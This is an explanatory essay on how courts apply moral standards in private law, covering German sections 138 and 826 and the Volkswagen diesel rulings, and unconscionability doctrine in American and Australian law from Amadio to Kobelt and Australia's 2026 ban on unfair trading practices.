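Section 138 remained in force in both German states after the war. In East Germany, a lawyer argued in 1952 that the socialist state had given the section new content, and that judges should discard the Imperial Court's formula because it expressed the outlook of an imperialist country. *Die Rolle der Generalklauseln in den Zivilentscheidungen des Obersten Gerichts der DDR* (Knauf, 2004) examines how the East German Supreme Court used the section between 1950 and 1958. West German courts kept the formula and interpreted it using the 1949 constitution, the Basic Law.

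The decisive ruling came in a dispute that began in 1950, when Erich Lüth, who ran Hamburg's press office, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan. Harlan had directed the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The new film's producer and distributor won an order against Lüth in a Hamburg court, which held that his call was intentional harm contrary to good morals under section 826.

The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that judgment on 15 January 1958. It held that basic rights protect citizens against the state and also express an objective order of values that affects all law. A film company cannot simply sue a critic for breaching its basic rights, but a civil judge must interpret private law, above all its general clauses, in the light of those rights. A judge who fails to do so violates the citizen's rights himself. Lüth had spoken on a matter of public concern and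 not for profit, so his call for a boycott did not offend good morals.

The court called the general clauses *Einbruchstellen*, points at which basic rights break into private law. Anstötz uses the same word for the way Nazi ideology entered private law. In the Lüth case, the constitution narrowed what counted as immoral. In the 1993 ruling on the daughter's bank guarantee, it required civil courts to intervene more.

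Article 3 of the constitution forbids the state to disadvantage anyone because of descent, race or faith, so no court could now repeat the Berlin reasoning about Manasse's name. Within the constitution's limits, judges still have to weigh one constitutional value against another.

Grunsky illustrates this with a 1957 ruling by the Federal Labour Court. A hospital's contract with a trainee nurse ended automatically if she married. The court held that clause void, relying on the protection of marriage, human dignity and the free development of personality. But the constitution also protects freedom of contract, and it does not rank that freedom against the values the court relied on. The judges also worried that such clauses would drive couples to live together unmarried, a concern that reflected a moral view of the 1950s. Grunsky welcomes the result but thinks the court chose between values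 rather than deducing its answer from the constitution's text.

The Constitutional Court was sometimes just as influenced by the attitudes of its time. In the same year it upheld the criminal ban on sex between men, which the Nazi government had made harsher in 1935. It relied partly on the "moral law", which Article 2 of the Basic Law names as a limit on personal freedom. The court took the teaching of the two main churches as evidence of what the moral law required.

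### Lovers' wills and paid sex

German courts have judged wills by the standard of good morals under very different regimes. A Nazi-era text in *Gelenkte Justiz* (1963) argues that section 138 voided any will in which a "German-blooded" person made a Jew their heir. A 1938 statute also let courts strike down wills that grossly offended "healthy popular feeling".

After the war, the typical dispute was about a married man who left his property to his lover. Courts held such a will void if he meant it to reward her for sex or to keep the affair going, and they readily presumed that he did. In 1970, a year after parliament abolished the crime of adultery, the Bundesgerichtshof gave up the presumption. Since then, anyone who challenges the will has had to prove that sex was the only motive, which is almost impossible if the couple lived together for years. A specific rule still protects the wife,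 who can claim half the value of her statutory share in money if she is disinherited.

The law on contracts for sex changed later. Until 2002 courts treated an agreement to pay for sex as void, so a prostitute could not sue a client who refused to pay. Under the Prostitution Act, in force since 1 January 2002, she can enforce payment once she has provided the agreed service, but the client has no right to demand the service. In 2007 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that providers of telephone sex could also claim their fees, which it had refused to allow in 1998.

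Shortly before the Act, the Berlin administrative court came unusually close to treating the decency formula as a question of fact. A district office wanted to close a café where prostitutes met their clients, arguing that it encouraged immorality. The judges looked at opinion polls and asked churches, trade unions and other organisations for their views. In December 2000 they ruled that voluntary prostitution by adults was no longer immoral in itself.

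They also relied on human dignity, arguing that a state that protects a prostitute's dignity against her will interferes with her freedom. In 1981, the Federal Administrative Court had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same constitutional article, holding that peep shows violated the dignity of the women performing in them even if the women had consented. The article's text had not changed in between, so the difference came from how judges understood dignity.

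Tying good morals to the constitution has therefore solved the gravest problem, because a court can no longer treat a person's descent as immoral. Disputes about sex, family and money have become disputes about which basic right weighs more, but judges still decide them by the morality of their time. Parliament sometimes settles a question for them, as it did for prostitution.

Even protection against the gravest abuses depends on institutions. The Nazi regime never formally repealed the Weimar constitution of 1919, which also guaranteed equality before the law. But Manasse had no constitutional court to which he could complain about the judges in Berlin, as Lüth later did about those in Hamburg.

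## German tort law: the Volkswagen rulings and damages for intentional immoral harm

Under section 826 of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends good morals must compensate them. Section 138 only makes an immoral deal void, but section 826 makes immoral conduct a wrong in itself, and a victim can claim damages even from someone they never had a contract with. The companies behind Veit Harlan's film sued Erich Lüth under section 826, and some sixty years later tens of thousands of diesel owners used it to sue Volkswagen.

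### Why financial loss needs a moral clause

German tort law imposes no general duty to avoid causing others financial loss. Its main provision, section 823(1), covers intentional or careless harm to life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right. A driver who carelessly dents a parked car has to pay for the repair, but a manufacturer who tricks someone into overpaying for a car that drives perfectly well has not damaged anything the buyer owned. Section 823(2) adds liability for breaking a law meant to protect the victim, such as the criminal ban on fraud, but only for the kind of loss that law is meant to prevent.

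Section 826 covers any loss, including purely financial loss, but requires much worse behaviour from the defendant. Many Volkswagen customers needed this section because they had bought from dealers. According to *„Abgasskandal“-Entscheidungen des BGH* (2020), a comment in the journal *Betriebs-Berater*, claims against a seller expire so quickly that buyers usually sued only the manufacturer.

In the leading judgment, BGH (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) ruled on Volkswagen's diesel engines on 25 May 2020. It applied the old decency formula to the overall character of the company's conduct. Under the court's case law, conduct that breaches a duty and causes financial loss is immoral only if it is also particularly reprehensible, which may follow from its aim, its means, the attitude behind it or its consequences. If the harm reaches the claimant only indirectly, the conduct must also be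 immoral towards the claimant.

A person acts intentionally under section 826 if they see that their conduct may harm others and accept this, even if they do not wish to do harm and have no idea who the victims will be or how many. Someone who overlooks an obvious danger is only negligent, so section 826 does not apply. This test is stricter than the one under section 138, where gross negligence about the facts can be enough.

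### The car that recognised its test

The claimant had bought a used VW Sharan from a dealer in January 2014 for €31,490. The software in its EA189 engine recognised the official emissions test and then fed more exhaust gas back into the engine, which lowers nitrogen oxide emissions. On the road it switched to a mode with higher emissions, so the car met the legal limits only during the test. EU law bans such software, known as a defeat device. Volkswagen had concealed it from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which approves new models before they go on sale, and in September 2015 admitted using it.

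Volkswagen had never dealt with this buyer, and its lawyers disputed that putting a car on the market amounts to a statement about it. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) thought this did not matter. It accepted that a company may try to raise its profits, but found Volkswagen's conduct reprehensible because the company had made a strategic decision to obtain approvals by deceiving the authority. Volkswagen had done this for years and sold more than a million such cars in Germany, indifferent to the buyers' losses and to rules that protect public health. Buyers cannot check a car's exhaust, so they rely on the approval procedure without thinking about it. Volkswagen exploited that trust, and the court treated this as equivalent to deceiving the buyers directly.

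That last step is the moral core of the judgment, and it is persuasive because the approval procedure exists partly so that buyers don't have to check for themselves. The ban on fraud would not have been enough for people who bought used cars. The obstacle in the BGH's *Betrug und vorsätzliche sittenwidrige Schädigung des Käufers eines vom sog. Abgasskandal betroffenen Gebrauchtwagens* (July 2020) was that a fraudster must seek a gain that mirrors the victim's loss. A used-car buyer's money goes to the seller, and Volkswagen had earned its profit years earlier, when the car was new.

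### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so the court had to decide whose state of mind counted as Volkswagen's. Under section 31 of the Civil Code, a company is liable for the conduct of its board members and of others who represent it in an important role. The claimant has to show that one of these people acted immorally and intentionally.

The former head of the development department was important enough, because the job is central to a global carmaker's business. According to the claimant, an engine technician had warned him in 2011 about illegal practices. Volkswagen said only that it did not know, and under the rules of civil procedure this counted as an admission.

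A car buyer cannot find out what directors discussed, so the board's knowledge was harder to establish. The BGH dealt with this by giving Volkswagen a secondary duty to explain itself. The buyer first had to offer enough signs that the board knew. He could point out that the decision affected engines worldwide and exposed both the group and the people who made it to serious risks. Volkswagen then had to describe its own inquiries and their results. It replied only that it had so far found no evidence that any board member was involved, and did not explain who had reported to whom. The court therefore treated the buyer's account as true.

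Volkswagen objected that the buyer could have called the former directors as witnesses. The court answered that people who risk prosecution can refuse to testify, so requiring the victim to rely on their testimony would leave the victim unprotected when the suspicion of a crime was strongest.

This makes section 826 usable against large companies, but someone must still have known. If subordinates did the immoral act, the company can be liable under section 831, unless it shows that it chose and supervised them properly. If everyone involved was merely careless, the victim has no claim under section 826.

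### A refund minus 52,229 kilometres

The buyer's car worked, and he had driven it throughout, but the BGH found that the contract itself was the damage. A buyer who is wrongfully led into an unwanted contract can suffer a loss even if the goods are worth their price, provided that the goods are not fully usable for the buyer's purposes and people generally would regard the purchase as unreasonable. In 2014 the Sharan carried a hidden risk that the authorities would restrict or ban its use. A software update in 2017 did not undo the damage, because the buyer had still been led into a contract he did not want.

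Treating the purchase itself as the harm also helped to establish intent. The managers may have hoped that nobody would ever discover the software, but they knew that no one aware of the risk would buy such a car without a large discount.

Volkswagen had to take the car back and refund the price, less a deduction for use. The court accepted an expected total life of 300,000 km. The car had done 20,000 km when the claimant bought it, which left 280,000, and he had driven 52,229 of them:

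€31,490 × 52,229 ÷ 280,000 = €5,873.90

He therefore received €25,616.10. On this formula, a buyer who drives the car to the end of its expected life gets nothing back.

The claimant called the deduction unfair and said it rewarded Volkswagen for dragging out lawsuits. The judges replied that a refund without it would come close to punitive damages, which German law does not recognise, and that a company that delays may have to pay interest. They also refused to draw on section 817's bar on reclaiming immoral payments, because it does not apply to damages. *Betriebs-Berater* called the court's diesel rulings milestones but said they ultimately gave buyers little hope.

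The effect on other cases was still large. Autoflotte's *BGH zum VW-Abgasskandal* (2020) reports that, by Volkswagen's count, about 60,000 claims over the same engine were pending, and that the company apparently planned to offer claimants a one-time payment and let them keep their cars. The BGH reviews immorality in full as a question of law, so one judgment could settle the main issue for all of these claims.

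### Buyers who came too late, and engines that disliked the cold

If liability depends on a company's attitude, it can end when the attitude changes. Volkswagen informed the stock market about the software on 22 September 2015 and then issued press releases. In July 2020, the BGH held that the company was not liable under section 826 to someone who bought a used car after these announcements. The BGH's *Vorsätzliche sittenwidrige Schädigung im Rahmen des Abgasskandals* (2021) repeats the reasoning that a court must consider everything the company did until the particular buyer suffered harm.

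The buyer's own knowledge does not decide such a case. Someone who hadn't followed the news could buy a car in 2016 with the same engine and software, but by then Volkswagen was no longer exploiting the ignorance of the whole market. The rules of proof can also work against late buyers. Under the BGH's *Dieselabgasskandal* (2023), if the KBA had already ordered measures and the media had reported them, the buyer must disprove the facts the manufacturer asserts in its defence.

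Other claims failed because of how the device worked. Many diesels have a "temperature window", software that reduces the recirculation of exhaust gas when the outside air falls below a set temperature. The software works the same way in the test as on the road, but the test takes place in a warm room. One German court noted that Germany's average annual temperature is below 12 degrees, the temperature at which one Volkswagen began to reduce its exhaust cleaning.

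The BGH's *Vorsätzliche sittenwidrige Schädigung des Käufers eines Diesel-Neufahrzeugs* (2021) established that fitting a temperature-dependent control is not immoral in itself. The people responsible must also have known that the device was illegal, or accepted that it might be. Buyers could rarely prove this. EU law allows a device that is necessary to protect the engine from damage, and manufacturers said they had relied on this exception. Section 826 depends on blame, so it does not cover an honest mistake about the exception, even though the car pollutes just as much.

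### From immorality to negligence

The Sharan buyer had also relied on section 823(2) in his 2020 case. EU law and a German regulation require manufacturers to issue a certificate with each new car, stating that the car complies with the rules. He argued that these provisions protect buyers, so a manufacturer that breaches them is liable under that section. The BGH rejected this because it did not think the provisions were meant to save buyers from unwanted contracts. It considered the point too clear to need a referral to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

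In case C-100/21, about a Mercedes with a temperature window, a regional court in Ravensburg asked the CJEU whether EU law protects individual buyers. According to its press release, *The purchaser of a vehicle equipped with an unlawful defeat device* (2023), the CJEU ruled on 21 March 2023 that EU law protects the individual buyer as well as the public. A buyer who suffers damage because of an illegal defeat device has a right to compensation from the manufacturer. Member states may set the details, as long as they don't make adequate compensation practically impossible or excessively difficult to obtain.

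German law changed three months later with the BGH's *Schadensersatzanspruch gegen Fahrzeughersteller bei Kauf eines Fahrzeugs mit unzulässiger Abschalteinrichtung* (2023). The case concerned a used diesel with a temperature window, which the KBA had examined without ordering a recall. The judges still reserved the full refund for intentional immoral harm, arguing that a careless breach of the rules is less blameworthy. But they now let the buyer claim the amount he had overpaid, even if the manufacturer was only negligent. The buyer must prove that the car contains a defeat device. The manufacturer must then prove that the device was lawful or that the company was not at fault.

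The overpayment is always between 5 and 15 percent of the price. The trial judge picks a figure in this range based on the risk of official restrictions, the seriousness of the breach and the degree of fault, and need not consult an expert. Evidence that market prices never fell, or that the true loss was greater, is irrelevant. This makes the range more rigid than the interest thresholds for loans, which allow exceptions. The BGH thought that less than 5 percent would be too little to have any effect on manufacturers, and that more than 15 percent would be disproportionate, because the law treats the breach as a minor regulatory offence and a manufacturer may have to pay every successive owner of the same car.

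The Sharan buyer would have received between €1,574.50 and €4,723.50 under this rule, and would have kept his car. In April 2023 Austria's supreme court held that buyers can hand back the car even if the manufacturer was only negligent. EU law allowed this but did not require it, so German judges chose their lower award.

Some lower courts disliked the new claim. One panel of the Munich appeal court, in OLG München (2023), rejected it outright a month later, reasoning that a flat percentage contradicts the main purpose of the emissions rules. Another panel followed the BGH that November. In that case, also cited as OLG München (2023), the buyer could not use section 826 because he had no concrete evidence of immoral conduct, but he won on the new claim under section 823(2).

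### More grounds for a claim, and often less money

The CJEU's *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025) strengthened the claim. The BGH had allowed a manufacturer to escape liability if the KBA had approved the device, or would have done so if asked. The CJEU rejected both excuses. It also made manufacturers liable for illegal devices that they install after the sale. One of the two claimants had bought an affected Volkswagen in 2016. In 2017, an update approved by the KBA replaced the test recognition with a temperature window, which the regional court also considered illegal. His claim over the first device had expired, but he could still have one over the second.

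The court in Luxembourg accepted the 15 percent limit on damages and a deduction for use, provided that the compensation remains adequate. German courts have since treated 5 to 15 percent as adequate.

The deduction can reduce the award to zero. The value of the buyer's use and the car's remaining value reduce the award once their sum exceeds what the car was really worth on the day of purchase. Suppose that the Sharan buyer had overpaid by 10 percent, or €3,149, so that the car was worth €28,341. After 200,000 km, his use would count for about €22,493. If he could still sell the car for €9,000, the total would be €31,493. That is €3,152 more than the car was worth at purchase, which exceeds his overpayment, so he would get nothing.

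The Munich appeal court (OLG München) reached this result twice in August 2025, in *Aufzehrung des Differenzschadens in Dieselfall durch Anrechnung der Nutzungsvorteile und des Restwerts* (2025) and *Kein Differenzschaden bei Erwerb eines mit einer unzulässigen Abschaltvorrichtung versehenen Fahrzeugs* (2025). In OLG München (2026), a buyer argued that the practice breached EU law and that the BGH had misread the CJEU. The manufacturer replied that the CJEU had confirmed the German approach. The CJEU did so only on condition that buyers receive adequate compensation, and it is hard to see how an award of zero meets that condition unless the buyer has lost nothing.

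The BGH has kept to its two levels of liability. On 29 April 2026, it again refused a full refund and sent the case back for the smaller claim (BGH, 2026). After a hearing in May 2026, the LG Karlsruhe, a regional court, ordered Volkswagen to pay one customer €816.08. Claims under section 826 also continue. In OLG München's *Anrechnung von Leasingerlösen als Vorteilsausgleichung auf den Schadensersatzanspruch des Leasinggebers in Dieselfall* (2026), the claimant was a leasing company that had never driven the cars itself, so the judges deducted its leasing income from its damages instead of using the usual formula based on kilometres.

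### What section 826 added to a ban that already existed

Volkswagen's test-recognition software was illegal from the start because EU law banned defeat devices. Section 826 therefore did not forbid conduct that was otherwise legal, so the diesel rulings are poor evidence that it reduces the harm the law permits. An AI agent that refuses illegal acts would have had to refuse to write the software because of the EU ban alone, without judging whether it violated good morals.

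The moral clause gave buyers a remedy. In May 2020 the same judges rejected the Sharan buyer's claim under the specific rules but awarded him over €25,000 under section 826. For almost three years section 826 was the main way for buyers to get money from the manufacturer, and it still lets them choose between returning the car and claiming the overpayment.

Because section 826 requires intent, owners of cars with temperature windows usually got nothing from the manufacturer in those years, although their cars carried much the same legal risk as the Sharan. A rule based on negligence could have helped them from the beginning. Between 2020 and 2023, the courts changed their reading of the EU provisions, whose text stayed the same. Section 826 may have made the earlier, narrow reading easier to accept, since it already provided a remedy in the worst cases, but the courts did not say so in their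 judgments.

People who bought after the disclosure may still lose under the newer rule. If a manufacturer clearly announced the device and arranged to remove it from used cars too, a court can find that the manufacturer was no longer negligent towards later buyers. The court can also doubt that these buyers would have refused to pay the price if they had known about the device.

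## Unconscionable bargains and conduct in American and Australian law

Common-law countries had no counterpart to section 138 of the German Civil Code when it took effect. Their courts took the power to undo immoral bargains from equity, a body of law that the English Court of Chancery developed to soften the ordinary legal rules. Chancery judges asked whether a person could in good conscience insist on a legal right. Australian judges still ask this. Australian statutes have also prohibited unconscionable conduct since 1986, and breaches now carry heavy penalties.

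### Exploiting a special disadvantage

What conscience requires has changed a good deal. Justice Edelman traced the history in the High Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Kobelt* (2019), a judgment on shop credit in remote Aboriginal communities. In the typical nineteenth-century case, an heir had sold or mortgaged a future inheritance to get cash. Even if the heir was an adult who understood the deal perfectly, Chancery set it aside unless the other party proved it was fair and reasonable. In 1867 the British parliament stopped courts from undoing such a sale merely because the price was low. By the mid-twentieth century, judges themselves required much more than an unfair price before they would set a bargain aside.

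The leading Australian case is *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). Giovanni and Cesira Amadio, aged 76 and 71, were Italian immigrants with little command of written English. They guaranteed the debts of their son's building company and mortgaged a property to the bank as security. They thought the guarantee was limited to A$50,000 and six months, but it had no limit on amount or time. The bank manager who brought the papers to their kitchen knew that the company was in trouble and did not check what their son had told them. When the company failed, the bank demanded almost A$240,000, but the High Court set the whole transaction aside.

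Under the test that courts take from this case, the weaker party must have a special disadvantage, one that seriously affects their ability to judge their own best interests. Poverty, illness, old age, drunkenness, illiteracy or the lack of a needed explanation can count, but a weak bargaining position is not enough. The stronger party must have known about the disadvantage, or ought to have known, and must have taken unconscientious advantage of it. They need not have been dishonest. The daughter in the German guarantee case would probably have passed this test too, since she was inexperienced and the bank's employee had played down the risk.

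*Stubbings v Jams 2* (2022) applied equity to a more elaborate scheme. Stubbings had no job or regular income and wanted to buy another house. The lenders practised asset-based lending, looking only at the value of the property they could seize and ignoring whether the borrower could repay. *Unconscionable conduct*, a barrister's note on the case, explains that they dealt with him through an intermediary who worked at a law firm. They kept the loan outside the consumer credit rules by lending to a shell company, with Stubbings as guarantor. They also collected certificates from a lawyer and an accountant stating that he had received independent advice.

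Stubbings soon defaulted. The trial judge found the lenders' conduct unconscionable, an appeal court disagreed because of the certificates, and the High Court restored the trial judge's decision. The High Court treated the certificates as a mere formality, since anyone who looked at Stubbings's finances could see that he was going to lose his property. The case is good evidence that a moral standard can catch conduct that specific rules miss, because the lenders had designed the loan to avoid those rules.

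### The American clause and Leff's objection

The American version is section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the judge applied to the Reynosos' freezer contract. The best-known American case, *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), involved sales made before the code took effect in Washington, D.C., but the federal appeal court there held that judges had the same power under the common law. Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on instalments from one store since 1957. Under the small print, the store spread each payment over all her purchases, so she owned none of them until she had paid for them all. In 1962 the store sold her a stereo for $514.95, knowing that she was raising seven children on a government stipend of $218 a month. When she stopped paying, it tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957.

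The court described unconscionability as the absence of meaningful choice for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back to the trial court for findings on both points.

Two years later the law professor Arthur Leff published *Unconscionability and the Code: The Emperor's New Clause*. He separated procedural unconscionability, which concerns how the parties reached their bargain (a hidden clause, for example), from substantive unconscionability, which concerns the terms themselves (such as a freezer priced at three times its retail value). American courts adopted the distinction, and many now require some of each, though more of one can make up for less of the other.

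Leff himself introduced it as part of an attack on section 2-302. The section does not define "unconscionable", and the official comment gives its aim as preventing oppression and unfair surprise, which Leff thought only restated the problem. He thought such a clause let judges strike down a contract without explaining what was wrong with it. After *Williams*, a store could not tell whether its mistake was the small print or selling an expensive stereo to a woman on welfare.

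Later cases answered part of this objection. The New York freezer judgments gave sellers some idea of which prices courts might find unconscionable, although the section's text stayed the same. Leff's other complaint is harder to answer. He argued in 1970 that case-by-case litigation is a poor way to control mass consumer sales, because a judgment helps one buyer and the seller can keep treating other buyers the same way.

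### How Australia made it an offence against the statute

Section 20 of the Australian Consumer Law bans conduct in trade or commerce that is unconscionable under the judge-made law, which makes the rule in *Amadio* a statutory duty. Section 21 goes further by banning conduct that is "in all the circumstances, unconscionable" in connection with the supply or purchase of goods or services. It states that the judge-made law does not limit this ban. The ban can apply to a whole system of selling, even if nobody identifies a particular victim, and to how a business carries out a contract as well as how it got the customer to sign. Almost identical provisions in the Australian Securities and Investments Commission Act (ASIC Act) cover financial services.

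Section 22 lists matters that a court may consider under section 21. They include:

- the parties' relative bargaining strength;
- conditions that the supplier did not reasonably need to protect its legitimate interests;
- whether the customer could understand the documents;
- undue influence, pressure or unfair tactics;
- the price and terms available elsewhere;
- risks that the supplier unreasonably failed to disclose;
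- how far each side acted in good faith.

A judge must consider every factor relevant to the case, but the list is not exhaustive, no factor has priority, and no set number of factors amounts to a breach. A business can learn from the list which features of its dealings a court will examine, but not how bad those features can be before the court finds a breach.

Regulators can sue without waiting for a customer to complain. Courts can order compensation, ban directors from managing companies and impose civil penalties, which go to the state. From November 2022, a company's maximum penalty was the greatest of A$50 million, three times its gain or 30 percent of its turnover during the breach. Guirguis reports in *Significant changes for Australian competition and consumer laws* that Parliament has since doubled the maximum penalties, to A$100 million per offence. Before drafting a contract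 like the Reynosos', an AI agent that refuses illegal acts would have to decide whether selling on those terms breaches section 21.

Parliament took decades to reach this version, partly because judges kept reading the word *unconscionable* as they had in equity. In 2003, the High Court decided a case under the narrower provision that became section 20. Tenants needed a new lease to sell their business, and the landlords would agree only if the tenants dropped a legal claim against them that later proved valid. The court held that the landlords had not acted unconscionably, because the tenants were under no special disadvantage. A broader provision for small businesses had existed since 1998, and one commentator had compared it to an Exocet missile, but a Senate committee counted only two findings of unconscionable conduct under it in its first ten years. The committee blamed the judges'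 narrow reading, and thought that many landlords and franchisors had behaved unethically without breaking the law.

In 1997 a parliamentary committee recommended the obvious remedy, replacing *unconscionable* with *unfair*, but the government kept the old word for certainty. The Senate committee considered the change again in 2008 and feared it would cause confusion. Parliament instead added more factors for courts to consider, and then a statement that judge-made law does not limit the ban on unconscionable conduct.

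### One shop, eleven judges

*ASIC v Kobelt* tested how far these developments had changed the law. Lindsay Kobelt ran a general store in Mintabie, about 1,100 km north of Adelaide. Nearly all his customers were Anangu, Aboriginal people who mostly lived in two settlements more than 100 km away by road. Of the 117 customers in the case, fewer than half could read and more than half could not add up.

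Kobelt sold customers groceries and old cars on credit through a system called "book-up". A customer handed over a debit card and its PIN. On payday Kobelt or his son withdrew all or nearly all the money, often between midnight and 1 am, so that the customer could not get to it first. At least half went towards the debt. Customers could use the rest only with Kobelt's agreement, and received it as groceries, cash or an order to another shop. He sometimes refused to let them buy sweets or chips.

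A car usually cost at least A$1,000 more on book-up than in cash, and Kobelt did not disclose this charge. On an A$4,000 car repaid over a year, the charge amounted to 43.4 percent interest, while a commercial lender would have charged about 15 percent for an unsecured loan. Two accountants could not work out from his records how much he had lent and how much customers had repaid.

But the customers had reasons to use the system. They had no bank nearby and could hardly have borrowed elsewhere. Some valued being able to get food between paydays. An anthropologist explained that Anangu custom obliges people to share money with certain relatives, and that leaving the card at the shop could protect a customer from such demands. Customers understood the basic arrangement, and many liked Kobelt. They could end the arrangement by cancelling the card or redirecting their income, and he rarely pursued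 those who did.

ASIC, the financial regulator, sued him. The trial judge held the system unconscionable and imposed a penalty of A$100,000. Three appeal judges unanimously reversed that finding, and the High Court upheld their decision by four votes to three. In all, four of the eleven judges thought the system unconscionable.

Part of the explanation is that the judges understood the statute differently. Justice Keane looked for the moral guilt of someone who preys on vulnerable people. Justice Gageler required conduct so far outside accepted commercial behaviour that it deserved condemnation, but did not insist that it fit equity's usual pattern. Justice Edelman thought that the repeated amendments had lowered the statute's threshold for unconscionable conduct.

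This can't explain the whole split. Justice Edelman would have reached the same result under the narrow test. Justices Nettle and Gordon, who also dissented, disagreed with Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Bell in the majority even though all four asked much the same question, whether Kobelt had taken unconscientious advantage of his customers' vulnerability.

The judges did not fully agree about the facts either. Only one of the six Anangu witnesses said they used book-up to avoid sharing money. Kiefel and Bell still relied on the anthropologist's general account, while Nettle and Gordon pointed out that he had no firm evidence that customers left their cards for this reason. The majority also gave little weight to the hidden charge on cars, because ASIC had not included it in its formal claim of unconscionability, but the dissenters thought it could not be ignored.

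The judges would probably still have disagreed even if they had settled these points. Nettle and Gordon said that the system was unreasonable even if it relieved customers of their relatives' demands. They said Kobelt could have used direct debits, kept the cards without the PINs, or taken only an agreed share of each payment, and they did not accept the defence that his credit was better than nothing. Kiefel and Bell replied that the law did not require him to invent a better form of credit.

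The judges disagreed mostly about how much consent counts when a person's other options are worse. Gageler thought that dismissing the customers' choice would deny the Anangu the respect due to them. Edelman answered that the customers had no real choice, and that giving weight to the choice they made could let any monopolist impose extortionate terms on people who need a service. Moral philosophers call this problem mutually beneficial exploitation, and they have not settled it either.

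The statutory list of factors was little help. Gageler found that some factors counted against Kobelt, such as his greater bargaining power, and that others counted in his favour, such as the absence of undue pressure. Edelman thought that almost every factor on the same list counted against Kobelt.

Judges applying the same statute to the same trial record can therefore disagree about what conscience requires, even with a list of factors to guide them. But one case cannot show how often this happens, and the highest court tends to hear the difficult ones. Gageler thought this case too unusual to offer much guidance. He also wrote that he would have had little difficulty finding the system unconscionable if it had locked customers into permanent debt, as ASIC alleged. The judges might all have agreed if the shopkeeper's conduct had been worse.

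A specific rule worked better against Kobelt. He sold cars on credit without a credit licence, and the finding that this broke the licensing law survived every appeal. A competent adviser could have told him in advance that he needed a licence, but not whether the rest of his system was lawful.

### Liability without a vulnerable victim

Global Compliance News' *Statutory unconscionable conduct clarified* (2021) describes the next important case, which involved Quantum Housing, a company that arranged investments in properties that qualified for a rental subsidy scheme. It pressed investors to replace their property managers with ones it had approved, and did not tell them about its commercial links with those managers. The company admitted unconscionable conduct and agreed on penalties with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator. The trial judge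 still refused to find that the conduct was unconscionable, because he read *Kobelt* as requiring a special disadvantage, and the investors had none.

The Full Federal Court reversed him in March 2021. It held that a breach of section 21 requires neither a special disadvantage nor the exploitation of any vulnerability, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 295* (2021). Justice Besanko, one of the three appeal judges who had found for Kobelt, also sat on this court. The penalties were not in dispute. Allens' *Full Federal Court clarifies law on unconscionable conduct* (2021) reports that the company's sole director had to pay A$50,000 and could not manage a corporation for three years.

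This is a defensible reading of *Kobelt*. Kiefel and Bell expressly left open whether special disadvantage is required, because ASIC had argued its case on the basis of special disadvantage. Gageler and the three dissenters did not treat it as essential in every case. But JD Supra's *Unconscionable conduct under the spotlight* notes that the High Court has not yet settled the question.

The High Court applied section 21 broadly in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A private college offered vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. It used to phone new students to check that they wanted the course, and it withdrew those who had not begun studying before the fees fell due. In 2015 it dropped these safeguards, although it knew that recruiters might enrol people who did not understand what they were signing. Johnson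 Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct* puts the college's revenue from unwitting or unsuitable students at about A$54 million.

Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* explains that the court found this unconscionable without evidence that the managers wanted students to suffer. A senior manager was also liable because he knew the essential facts, even if he did not think of the conduct as unconscionable. Section 826 of the German code also covers people who foresee harm and accept it, so the two laws differ less than they seem to. Both make it risky for a company to remove a safeguard that it knows people need.

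Edelman was still uneasy about the standard. In a passage that *Birds and unconscionability* (2024) reprints, he recalled the complaint that *unconscionable* is about as useful to a lawyer as "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist. In an earlier case, he had hoped that comparing decisions would gradually give the word more content. *Quantum Housing* and *Productivity Partners* add some content, because businesses now know they can break the law by hiding a conflict of interest from investors or by removing checks from a risky enrolment process.

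Section 21 also applies to sales in phone shops. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Optus, one of Australia's biggest telecommunications companies, to pay A$100 million for sales to 429 people between 2019 and 2023. Sales staff, who earned commission, had pressed customers to buy phones and contracts that they did not want, could not use or could not afford. Many customers had a mental disability, were unemployed or spoke English as a second language, and many were First Nations people from remote areas. Some lived where Optus had no coverage. Optus sometimes sent debt collectors after customers even when it knew about the improper sales.

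Section 21 covers a salesperson who sells several phones to a confused customer without saying anything false, which a ban on misleading statements would not. Optus's penalty came to about A$233,000 for each customer. But Optus admitted the conduct and agreed with the ACCC on the amount to propose, so the case shows little about how judges decide what is against conscience when the parties disagree. It also raises doubt about whether such penalties deter other companies, because Optus's improper sales continued for about two years after a court ordered its rival Telstra to pay A$50 million in 2021 for similar sales to 108 Indigenous customers.

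### Why Australia is adding a ban on unfair trading

On 2 July 2026, the Australian Parliament passed a general ban on unfair trading practices towards consumers, which will apply from 1 July 2027. A practice is unfair if it manipulates the consumer and causes, or is likely to cause, detriment, according to Bright Law's *Unfair trading practices ban passed by Parliament*. The harm need not be financial. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australia cracks down on unfair trading practices* reports that the final text is wider than the government's first draft.

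The Australian government's main examples are everyday irritations. The Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026) describes a subscription that takes 30 seconds to start and half a day to cancel, and fees that appear only at the checkout. When the government introduced the Bill in April, the Treasury's *Banning unfair trading tricks and traps* (2026) also referred to the cost of living and to businesses that rely on confusion or sheer exhaustion.

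A court would struggle to call a tedious cancellation page unconscionable if each customer loses only a few dollars, because the word implies serious wrongdoing. The page may also mislead no one, in which case the ban on misleading conduct does not apply. Such practices are a good example of the lawful-harm gap. Under the new test, a judge considers their effect on the consumer and does not have to condemn the business as immoral.

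It is less clear that the new test would have helped Kobelt's customers. He arguably manipulated them by hiding the charge on cars, but most of them knew he would empty their accounts. A court would again have to decide whether the arrangement harmed people who preferred it to no credit.

The Parliament of Australia's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) supplements the general ban with specific rules that a company can follow without predicting anyone's moral judgment. These rules require businesses to disclose transaction charges alongside the base price and to offer subscribers an easy way to cancel, with an online option in certain cases.

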